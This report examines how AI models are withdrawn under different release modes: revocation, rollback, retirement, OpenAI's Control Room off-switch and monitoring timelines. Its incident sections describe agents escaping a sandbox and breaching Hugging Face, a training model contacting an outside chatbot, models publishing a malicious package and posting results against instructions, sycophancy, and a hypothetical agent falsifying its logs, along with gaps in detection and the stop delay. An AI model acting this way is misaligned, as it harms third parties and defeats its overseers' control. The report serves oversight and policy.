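# Recalling or shutting down a dangerous AI model under different release modes

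## What recalling an AI model means, and how models are released

Recalling an AI model means taking it out of use everywhere it runs, including on computers its developer does not own. How much of this the developer can do depends mostly on how it released the model, because that determines who has a copy and whose computers run it.

Suppose a company learns that its language model, given a certain kind of prompt, writes working code for attacking hospital networks. Most of the company's customers use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the company's servers and returns the answers. A bank runs a licensed copy on machines rented from a cloud provider. Hobbyists, researchers and rival firms have downloaded the model from a public website where the company posted it.

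The company can cut off the API customers itself by refusing their requests. It has to ask the bank to shut down its copy. The company can cite the contract, or try a remote off-switch if its engineers built one into the installation, but the bank runs the machines. The company cannot disable the public copies. Taking down the web page prevents new downloads from that page, but every existing copy still works.

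### What has to stop running

People who download a model get a large file of numbers, called weights, which can be copied like any other data. Training produces the weights, and they define how the model behaves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 405 billion of them. Loading it takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory if each weight is stored in 16 bits, or 405 gigabytes if each is rounded to 8 bits (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*).

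Running a model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into its processors' memory, takes in a prompt and calculates an output. This requires the weights and enough hardware, but nothing else from the developer. Each copy runs independently, so deleting the original does not affect the others. A model therefore stops only when every machine that holds a copy stops running it.

Those machines can be hard to find. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper on cutting the electricity to an out-of-control system, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

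### Who holds the weights, and who can command the machines

Irene Solaiman, of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, introduced the idea of sorting AI releases by degree of openness, rather than as simply open or closed, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Greater openness makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control.

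Her gradient covers several concerns, including who can study a system and how much power its maker accumulates. For withdrawing a model, release modes differ mainly in who holds the weights and who can control the machines that run them.

| Release mode | Who holds the weights | Who can command the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-run model | The developer | The developer |
| Managed cloud | The developer and the cloud platform | The cloud platform |
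| Customer-controlled deployment | The developer and each customer | The customer, and any firm that rents it the hardware |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Each holder, and any firm that rents it the hardware |

Some of the 2023 levels merge under these questions. A chat website and an API are the same case if the developer runs both. Publishing training data along with the weights makes almost no difference to a recall, although it matters a great deal to researchers. Staged release is a schedule, as when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. But cloud access has to be divided into more than one case, because when a platform such as Amazon Bedrock hosts another company's model and sells access to it, someone other than the developer has some control over the machines.

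Often more than one party can shut down a model. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a given switch and can carry out an order to use it. That party need not be the model's developer or owner. For example, if someone downloads open weights and runs them on a rented server, the server provider can switch it off, but a machine at home has no such provider.

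Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer has no direct way to shut down a model it has licensed out. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model for private use, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the result as an agent (a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its output) in rented space at a shared data center. The license covers what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. The data-center operator could turn the machines off, but it may be unwilling or hard to reach, and getting a court order takes time.

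A model's release mode can also change without the developer's consent. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. She also calls restricting downloads to approved users unreliable, because a developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass the files on. The restriction still makes the files harder to get, but the developer cannot be sure how many copies exist.

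The main point of *Beyond Release* is the distinction between release, meaning whether a component such as a model's weights is available, and access, meaning whether people have the hardware, skills and interfaces to use it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running even the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at a cost of about $200,000 for the chips alone, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Solaiman's talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain how an open model can go unused because people lack the hardware, while a closed one with a simple chat window reaches many people, including bad actors.

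The cost of hardware helps a recall somewhat, since a copy that nobody can afford to run does no harm. This protection is limited, because rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 already cuts the minimum for Llama from eleven processors to eight, and outsiders can use further training or compression to produce derivative models that need less hardware. Renting hardware is also cheaper than buying it, although the rental provider can be alerted to what is going on.

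### Revocation, rollback, retirement, shutdown and recall

News reports and bills use "kill switch" for nearly any way of taking a model away. The actions it covers have different effects.

Revocation ends access for one user, a group or everyone. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it disabled access for everybody. A developer can still run a model after revoking everyone else's access.

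A rollback replaces a model with an earlier version. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous, describes a hypothetical scenario in which attackers use a leaked model to break through the safety filters of a stronger one. In that scenario, companies and regulators hold emergency meetings on whether to withdraw other models or roll them back to less capable versions. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that when this is unclear, the developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

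Retirement is the scheduled end of a version's service, after a notice that the industry calls deprecation. A developer might announce in March that it will stop serving a version in September. The notice period is meant to give customers time to move, but the delay makes retirement a poor tool for an emergency.

Shutting down a model means stopping all inference on the machines that a given party controls. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which had begun producing toxic messages, within 16 hours and without needing anyone else to act.

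Recall also covers the copies on other people's machines. For the model in the opening example, the company would have to stop running it on its own servers, and the bank and everyone who had downloaded the files would have to stop running their copies. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because, they argue, the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable.

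### Response time and surviving copies

How well a withdrawal has worked comes down to how long it took and what it left running.

Response time runs from the first harmful act to the stop. It has three parts:

response time = detection + decision + execution

A person or a piece of software has to notice the harm, someone has to decide that it justifies a stop, and then the stop has to take effect. The decision and its execution should be timed separately, because engineering can shorten execution considerably but does little to speed up a committee that cannot agree. O'Brien and colleagues instead treat the decision as the start of execution.

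Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November 2026, gives every research job an identifier, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the inference engine checks whether that identifier still has permission, and it refuses once a stop instruction has arrived. The last output comes at most 35 seconds after the instruction. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which saves checking each one afresh. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to intervene, so they don't include the time taken to reach that decision. The figure is OpenAI's own, without independent test results behind it, and it applies to research work. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers.

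Software can do some of the detecting and deciding. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model monitors each of OpenAI's most advanced models during training and can send the stop instruction itself. OpenAI credits this monitor with catching a September incident in which a model in training used internet address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. An automatic trigger cuts the decision time to almost nothing but risks false alarms, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how many of its interventions were due to false alarms.

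For older withdrawals, only the total time is known, not how long the decision took. Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that invented facts, within three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that many customers depend on. If so, the decision would delay the withdrawal of a popular model even when the shutdown itself is quick.

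The other measure is the number of surviving copies, which are those that can still run after the recall is carried out. If the company in the opening example shuts off its API and nobody has stolen the weights, no copies survive in that channel. The bank's copy survives until the bank acts, and so does any backup the bank has forgotten. Nobody knows how many public copies exist, and each may have derivative models under other names.

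A fast response can still produce a bad result on this second measure. Deleting a download page is quick but leaves every earlier download intact. A slow response can also worsen the result, because if an agent can set itself up on new machines, each hour of delay adds copies that the order will miss. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can spread to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

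### Three situations that need different responses

A rogue AI pursues goals that its developer and operator did not intend, against their instructions. An agent that carries out a criminal's instructions is not rogue, though its victims may be unable to tell the difference. Who can stop either kind of system depends on whose model it uses and where that model is running.

In the simplest case, an agent misbehaves while its developer is serving it. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, all while running as part of OpenAI's own test. Such an agent needs new model output for every move, so cutting off inference halts it even if the surrounding program keeps running. No copy survives elsewhere unless the agent has taken the weights out. The weak point is detection, since the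 developer has to notice the misbehavior before stopping it. Cutting off inference also doesn't secure passwords the agent has already stolen. Two members of Congress responded to the incident with a bill that would require developers to keep the means to restrict, throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). That requirement suits this case better than the other cases.

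A user may also launch an agent and direct it, for instance to break into company networks through a paid API account. The agent program may run on the user's own laptop, but the model runs elsewhere, so the developer can cut off access by revoking the account. Feldgoise and colleagues list blocking internet addresses and restricting API access among the suitable tools. Innocent customers can keep their access if the developer can tell them apart from the attacker. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer cannot. It considers keeping access for trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could hack into those accounts, and removes the model for everyone. A user whose account is revoked can still connect the same program to a different model.

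Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer shut the model down on its own. The copy may come from a public download, a leak, a theft or a license like the one in the Brown scenario. In that scenario, the agent gives its operator falsified logs and breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks. The developer can shut down its own servers at any point in those weeks, but this does not slow the agent. Colgan and colleagues rank the remaining options from least to most blunt. First, the data-center operator can switch off the machines. If it refuses, the authorities can try to have the site cut off from the internet, but this requires reaching many private network companies, and missing even one connection is a problem. The last option is to cut the site's grid power, though backup generators may keep the machines running.

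## Cutting off a model that only its developer runs

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can stop everyone from using the model without anyone's permission, or it can impose a milder restriction. A full shutdown takes the model away from every honest customer as well as the attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that developers will act sooner if they have smaller steps available. They describe five classes of restriction, which cover users, frequency of use, capabilities, use cases and shutdown. All five assume that the developer, or some other party upstream of the customer, controls access through an interface, as with GPT-4 or Claude, so the plan leaves out open models.

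### Five classes of restriction

Restricting users is the narrowest response. The developer can put people or groups on a blocklist, identifying them by internet address or verified identity. This suits misuse by a few accounts that the developer can pick out. If the attackers are too numerous or too well hidden, the developer can instead use an allowlist, which cuts off everyone except the users it names. Both lists depend on knowing who the users are. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but many people reach a model through another company's app. The developer learns who they are only if that company checks identities and shares the results.

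Limits on frequency suit harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. The developer can cap prompts per hour, the calls a model makes to outside software, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly prompt limit at customers' request, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilize a small country's government, while other agents search for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in areas like emergency services and energy. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more tracking.

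Capability restrictions let customers keep using the model but reduce what it can do. Filters can screen its output for code that looks like malware or for the genetic sequences of viruses, and O'Brien and colleagues consider filtering especially suited to stopping the spread of biological and chemical weapon designs. To make long, complicated tasks harder, the developer can shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) or reset each session after a set number of prompts. If customers have been bringing out dangerous skills by training the model further, the developer can stop allowing that training. The developer can also limit the model's autonomy, for example by preventing it from setting itself new sub-goals or by letting it answer questions but not carry out tasks.

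Training a dangerous skill out of the model is less dependable. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of adjusting a model's behavior, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

Use-case restrictions suit a model that is acceptable for most work but too unreliable for some of it. A usage policy can forbid high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, where people could get hurt if the model failed or the developer suddenly withdrew it. The developer can also offer narrower versions trained for a single task, or disconnect the model from tools such as a web browser. A written ban has little effect if the developer doesn't know what its customers are building, so these restrictions also need identity checks.

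Shutdown can mean pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the part of the data center that hosts it, or destroying the model and its associated data. The developer can add a moratorium, which keeps the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. O'Brien and colleagues intend these measures for catastrophic misuse, severe social or economic damage, and dangers from the model itself, such as deception or power-seeking. Blocking users who misuse the model doesn't prevent harm that can arise from proper use by an authorized customer.

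But a shutdown can break the applications customers have built, drive those customers to a competitor and, in some industries, lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think companies may need regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives before they will shut down a model when they should.

A developer can combine these measures. For example, it might let ordinary customers use the full model but allow only outside auditors to fine-tune it. It can also decide in advance which restrictions start automatically. Automatic triggers suit failures that happen faster than people can react, and they hold the developer to thresholds it has committed to. People still need to be able to impose restrictions manually, because monitors miss some failures and some cases need careful thought.

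### Preparing to use them

Having the tools is not enough if staff have to work out in the middle of an incident who may use them. O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-stage process from cybersecurity:

1. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger a restriction, and decides who can order one. It arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model and writes into their contracts that it may restrict access.
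2. In monitoring and analysis, staff and software collect data on how the model behaves and what people do with it, and pass worrying cases to the people who can decide.
3. In execution, the developer chooses a restriction and applies it, informs the authorities and its customers, and moves dependent customers to their fallbacks.
4. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and investigates the cause.

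They suggest putting one team in charge of all this, probably a security operations center, which monitors a company's systems around the clock.

The process is a proposal, and its worked examples are invented. OpenAI went through something similar in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw unwanted behavior during limited internal use that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole session, whereas earlier controls looked at one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to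 be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Pausing was easy in this case because the users were inside OpenAI and no outside customer lost a service.

### How a central stop works

A stop order needs a mechanism that can stop a job even if the job's own code does not respond. OpenAI put its off-switch in the inference layer, which every job must use to get output from a model. Raj reports that the company decided against putting a switch in each research job's code because that code is scattered across many teams and changes often. The inference layer has fewer and more uniform paths.

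The result is Control Room. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) follows a job through the system:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives an ID. The registration ties the job to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
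2. The job attaches this ID to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, which runs the model on the processors, asks Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model generates a response and the engine returns it.
4. A person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop the job, and Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. The job's code is still running and can send another request. The engine checks the ID, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses.

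One ID covers every model and inference engine that a job uses, according to CIOL, so one instruction can stop a job that uses several models.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because a job can keep getting output on a cached permission until that permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. For now, an agent may have time to run a few more commands after someone orders it to stop.

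OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system built to keep working when other systems fail. It is also designed to fail closed, meaning that it stops model output if it goes down itself. The Insider reports that all requests are blocked until the service is restored, whether a fault or an attacker took it down. At launch this rule applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

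If the system let requests through during an outage, an intruder or an agent could disable its safeguards by crashing it. Blocking requests during an outage, known as failing closed, prevents this, but one fault can then halt research across the company. A laboratory can tolerate that interruption more easily than a hospital whose software depends on the model.

OpenAI has deployed Control Room for research workloads, where it says the need is greatest. It says its customer-facing models run on more centralized infrastructure, which has separate shutdown systems.

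The design also depends on every inference engine requesting permission. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. An outsider's machine running copied weights would never request permission.

### Noticing the problem and deciding to act

OpenAI had set time limits for the earlier steps in August, three months before it announced Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes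 that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff stop a job if they cannot rule out that something dangerous is happening. People still have to stop it themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the flagged process as "immediately halted", which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on September 2 that it was working toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

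If the alert and the review each take their full half hour and Control Room takes its full 35 seconds, the model stops 60 minutes and 35 seconds after the monitor first picks up the activity. Execution accounts for only about 1% of that time. The real response time could be much longer than an hour, because the clock starts only when the monitor picks something up, which could be a day after an agent's first harmful act.

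OpenAI estimates that close monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. The company requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. On August 7 it concluded that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. Its earlier monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and left out some training and inference that involved tools.

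The September incident, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, tested these arrangements. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was well within the target for an alert. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

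If the August rule applied to this alert, the team missed the deadline for a pause by about two hours. Control Room should remove the technical part of such a delay, because one instruction now stops a job's output regardless of the job's own code. Someone who is unsure whether to give that instruction can still cause an equally long delay.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The main failure was detection when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test in July 2026. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had recognized its own part in it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found that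 about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI was running the test and could have stopped it at any time, but nine days passed between the start of the attack and its discovery. A faster off-switch would not have helped during those days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

The company later replayed the recorded activity to test whether its expanded monitoring would have caught the attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even after a half-hour review, the company would have had more than a day to stop them before the breach.

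That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this attack when it tested the new safeguards against it, and the next attack may look different. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert, and in September they hesitated over a real alert.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it stopped the test and also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models and resumed it on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet,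 according to The Insider.

### Banning an attacker's accounts

When outsiders misuse a model, the developer has to identify their accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

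Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. A ban can take effect quickly, but it covers only the accounts that investigators have found, so the attackers could have kept using any that Anthropic had not yet linked to them. Banning the first account immediately also warns the attackers while their other accounts are still unknown.

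Anthropic could have ended the group's access faster by shutting Claude down for everyone, but that would have cut off all its other customers and would not have undone the break-ins. The attackers had already got into a small number of the targets, where they used Claude to collect passwords, extract private data and create backdoors (hidden ways of getting back in). The bans ended their use of those accounts but did not recover the stolen data or remove the backdoors.

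### What a shutdown leaves behind

Shutting down a model prevents new actions but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. For example, if an agent has sent a stolen password or access key to its operator, the operator can still log in after the model stops running. The organization that issued the credential has to cancel it, which requires knowing that it was stolen. Changing one employee's password does little if the agent also copied an access key for a shared server.

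Scripts can also keep running after the developer cuts off the model. An agent may write and start a program that copies new files to an outside server every night, and the program doesn't need the model again. Control Room leaves a job's own code running after it cuts off the model, so somebody has to end any harmful process separately. OpenAI can do that on its own machines, but if the script is on a victim's computer, the victim has to find and remove it.

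Software that a model publishes can affect people the model never targeted. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python code. The package ran on 15 systems, and shutting down Mythos 5 would not have removed it from any of them. PyPI can delete a package to prevent new installations, but the owners of machines that already have it must remove their own copies and check what the code did.

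Information that a model has released can also keep spreading after its developer shuts it down. In one harmless incident, OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train a small language model in a public speed contest. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also posted the result on the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted during another company's evaluation. If the model had posted instructions for breaking into a widely used program, people would likewise have read them before OpenAI closed the posting.

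Cleaning up after an agent therefore depends on good records of what it did. The developer's logs may be the only full list of the passwords it read, the programs it started and the files it published, and victims may not know they were affected until the developer tells them. This is a reason to be careful with the most drastic form of shutdown in O'Brien and colleagues' list, in which the developer destroys the model and its associated data. If the logs are destroyed too, victims may never find out which passwords they have to change.

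## Rolling back and retiring model versions

A developer that withdraws a faulty model can usually offer an older or newer version in its place. How quickly customers move to that version depends partly on which model name they have written into their software.

### Pinned versions and aliases

Every API request includes a model name. Some names contain a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and refer to one fixed version, or snapshot. A customer who uses such a name has pinned the version and gets the same model until the developer shuts that snapshot down. Other names are aliases, such as chat-latest, which point to whichever version the developer chooses. OpenAI points chat-latest to the newest model that paying ChatGPT users get. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias to a new snapshot on November 24, 2026, and will keep updating it regularly.

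Customers may not notice when a provider points an alias to a different model version. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that the company secretly repointed its audio model aliases.

Aliases let a developer withdraw a version quickly. The developer points the alias to a replacement, and customers get it on their next request without editing any code. A bad update spreads just as fast. Pinning protects customers from bad updates, but if the pinned version is the dangerous one, they keep using it until the developer shuts it down. After that, their requests fail until they change the model name in their code. The developer could redirect those requests to another model, but customers pin a version so that their software never runs on a model they haven't tested.

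To withdraw a version completely, the developer has to repoint every alias that leads to it, shut down the snapshot itself, and deal with any models that customers have fine-tuned from it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same date as the model they are based on.

Customers can find this confusing. In another forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether the alias gpt-5-mini will still work after its dated snapshot shuts down, and whether switching to the alias is a safe way to migrate. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on December 11, 2026, so switching to the alias isn't safe.

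### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was overly agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem, partly because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

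The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

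The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm while the faulty version was still running. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

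The response therefore took about five days from when the first users received the update. Detection took roughly three of those days, and restoring the old version took one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay exposed many of them to the update.

OpenAI discusses only ChatGPT in both of its accounts, so the effect on API customers is uncertain. The programmer Willison (2025) describes the GPT-4o in ChatGPT as a custom model, and customers who had pinned a dated API version should have seen no change. The likely exception is chatgpt-4o-latest, a model name that let API customers try OpenAI's latest improvements for chat. Customers who used that name may have received both the bad update and the rollback.

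Six weeks later, OpenAI rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This kind of monitoring would probably have missed GPT-4o's fault, because agreeing too readily with a user doesn't usually break a content rule.

### Notice periods

Ordinary retirements take much longer than rollbacks. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants and image generators. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*, and its recent retirements have stayed close to that minimum. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on June 5, 2026, and stopped serving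 it on August 5.

Those dates don't bind every company that hosts the model. Anthropic's schedule covers its own API and Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates. Snowflake, a data platform, planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on May 1, more than six weeks before Anthropic's date of June 15, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, gives 14 days' notice but may adjust this to match a developer's schedule.

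The companies retire these models for mostly practical reasons. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI said in an email, which customers shared in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, that it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Six months is sensible for such retirements because customers need time to test the replacement and fix whatever it breaks, but if the model were dangerous, an attacker could use it during those same six months.

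OpenAI therefore reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. It also sometimes gives less than its minimum notice in ordinary cases. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for the remaining dated API versions of GPT-4o, half the minimum in its policy for generally available models. But it gave almost three months' notice for a preview version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, when the policy allowed about two weeks.

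OpenAI labels a model "shutdown" once it stops accepting requests through the standard API, but some customers may be able to keep using it by buying dedicated capacity. An emergency shutdown would have to stop that use too.

### The partial retirement of GPT-5.5

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex. API access didn't change, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. Jin (2026) had reported the date on September 17 in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, so users had about four weeks to prepare.

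Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that Codex users who signed in with a subscription lost the model, while those who connected with an API key could keep it. Specialized versions also stayed in service. According to Releasebot, OpenAI told approved life-science customers at the end of October that they could keep using GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, even as it introduced a GPT-6 successor. The cybersecurity preview was due to run until February 2027. By mid-November, OpenAI had still not listed an API shutdown date for GPT-5.5.

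This caused no safety problem, because OpenAI was tidying up its products, not responding to a danger. If GPT-5.5 had been dangerous, the same steps would have removed it for people chatting in a browser but left it available to programmers, including anyone automating an attack. To stop the model everywhere, OpenAI would have needed a complete list of the products, names and specialized versions that relied on it.

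### Customers who depend on a model

Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone relied on them. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI first tried to remove it.

OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. VentureBeat reported that developers using GPT-4o's chat version through the API had about three months to switch before that access also ended in February. OpenAI is due to shut down the last dated API versions on January 14, 2027, about 17 months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT.

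The removal of GPT-4o is only partly comparable to those of Tay and Galactica, which were producing output that embarrassed their makers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 to simplify its menu of models. Strong objections from users led OpenAI to restore it, but the company might well have refused if the model had been dangerous.

The April rollback also suggests that a large user base need not delay a withdrawal. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, yet OpenAI replaced the faulty version in about a day once it had decided to. Those users kept a familiar model and lost only an update that was a few days old. Going by these few cases, users seem to resist losing a familiar model much more than returning to its previous version.

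Business customers can also get extra time. When OpenAI retired several models from ChatGPT in February 2026, enterprise customers kept access to the GPT-5 models until February 19, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets a customer's administrator turn on older models during a transition period. Such exceptions make an ordinary retirement easier to accept, but the developer has to cancel them all in an emergency.

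### Fallback models and shared faults

Customers have less reason to resist a withdrawal if another model can take over. ChatGPT already switches users between models for ordinary reasons. It moves paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, it moved existing conversations to newer models.

API customers have to arrange their own fallback, and they can test a second model in advance. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, which helps with planned retirements. A sudden withdrawal, like that of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, may come without such a date, so customers also need to program their software to call the second model when a request to the first fails.

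Rolling back to an older version only helps if that version doesn't have the same fault, which depends on when in training the fault arose. OpenAI makes ChatGPT updates by taking a base model already trained on a huge amount of data and training it further to adjust its behavior. If that later stage caused the fault, as OpenAI believes it did with GPT-4o, an earlier version may be free of it. But if the base model learned how to write dangerous malware, every version built on it may be able to do so. A smaller model trained to imitate it could have the same ability.

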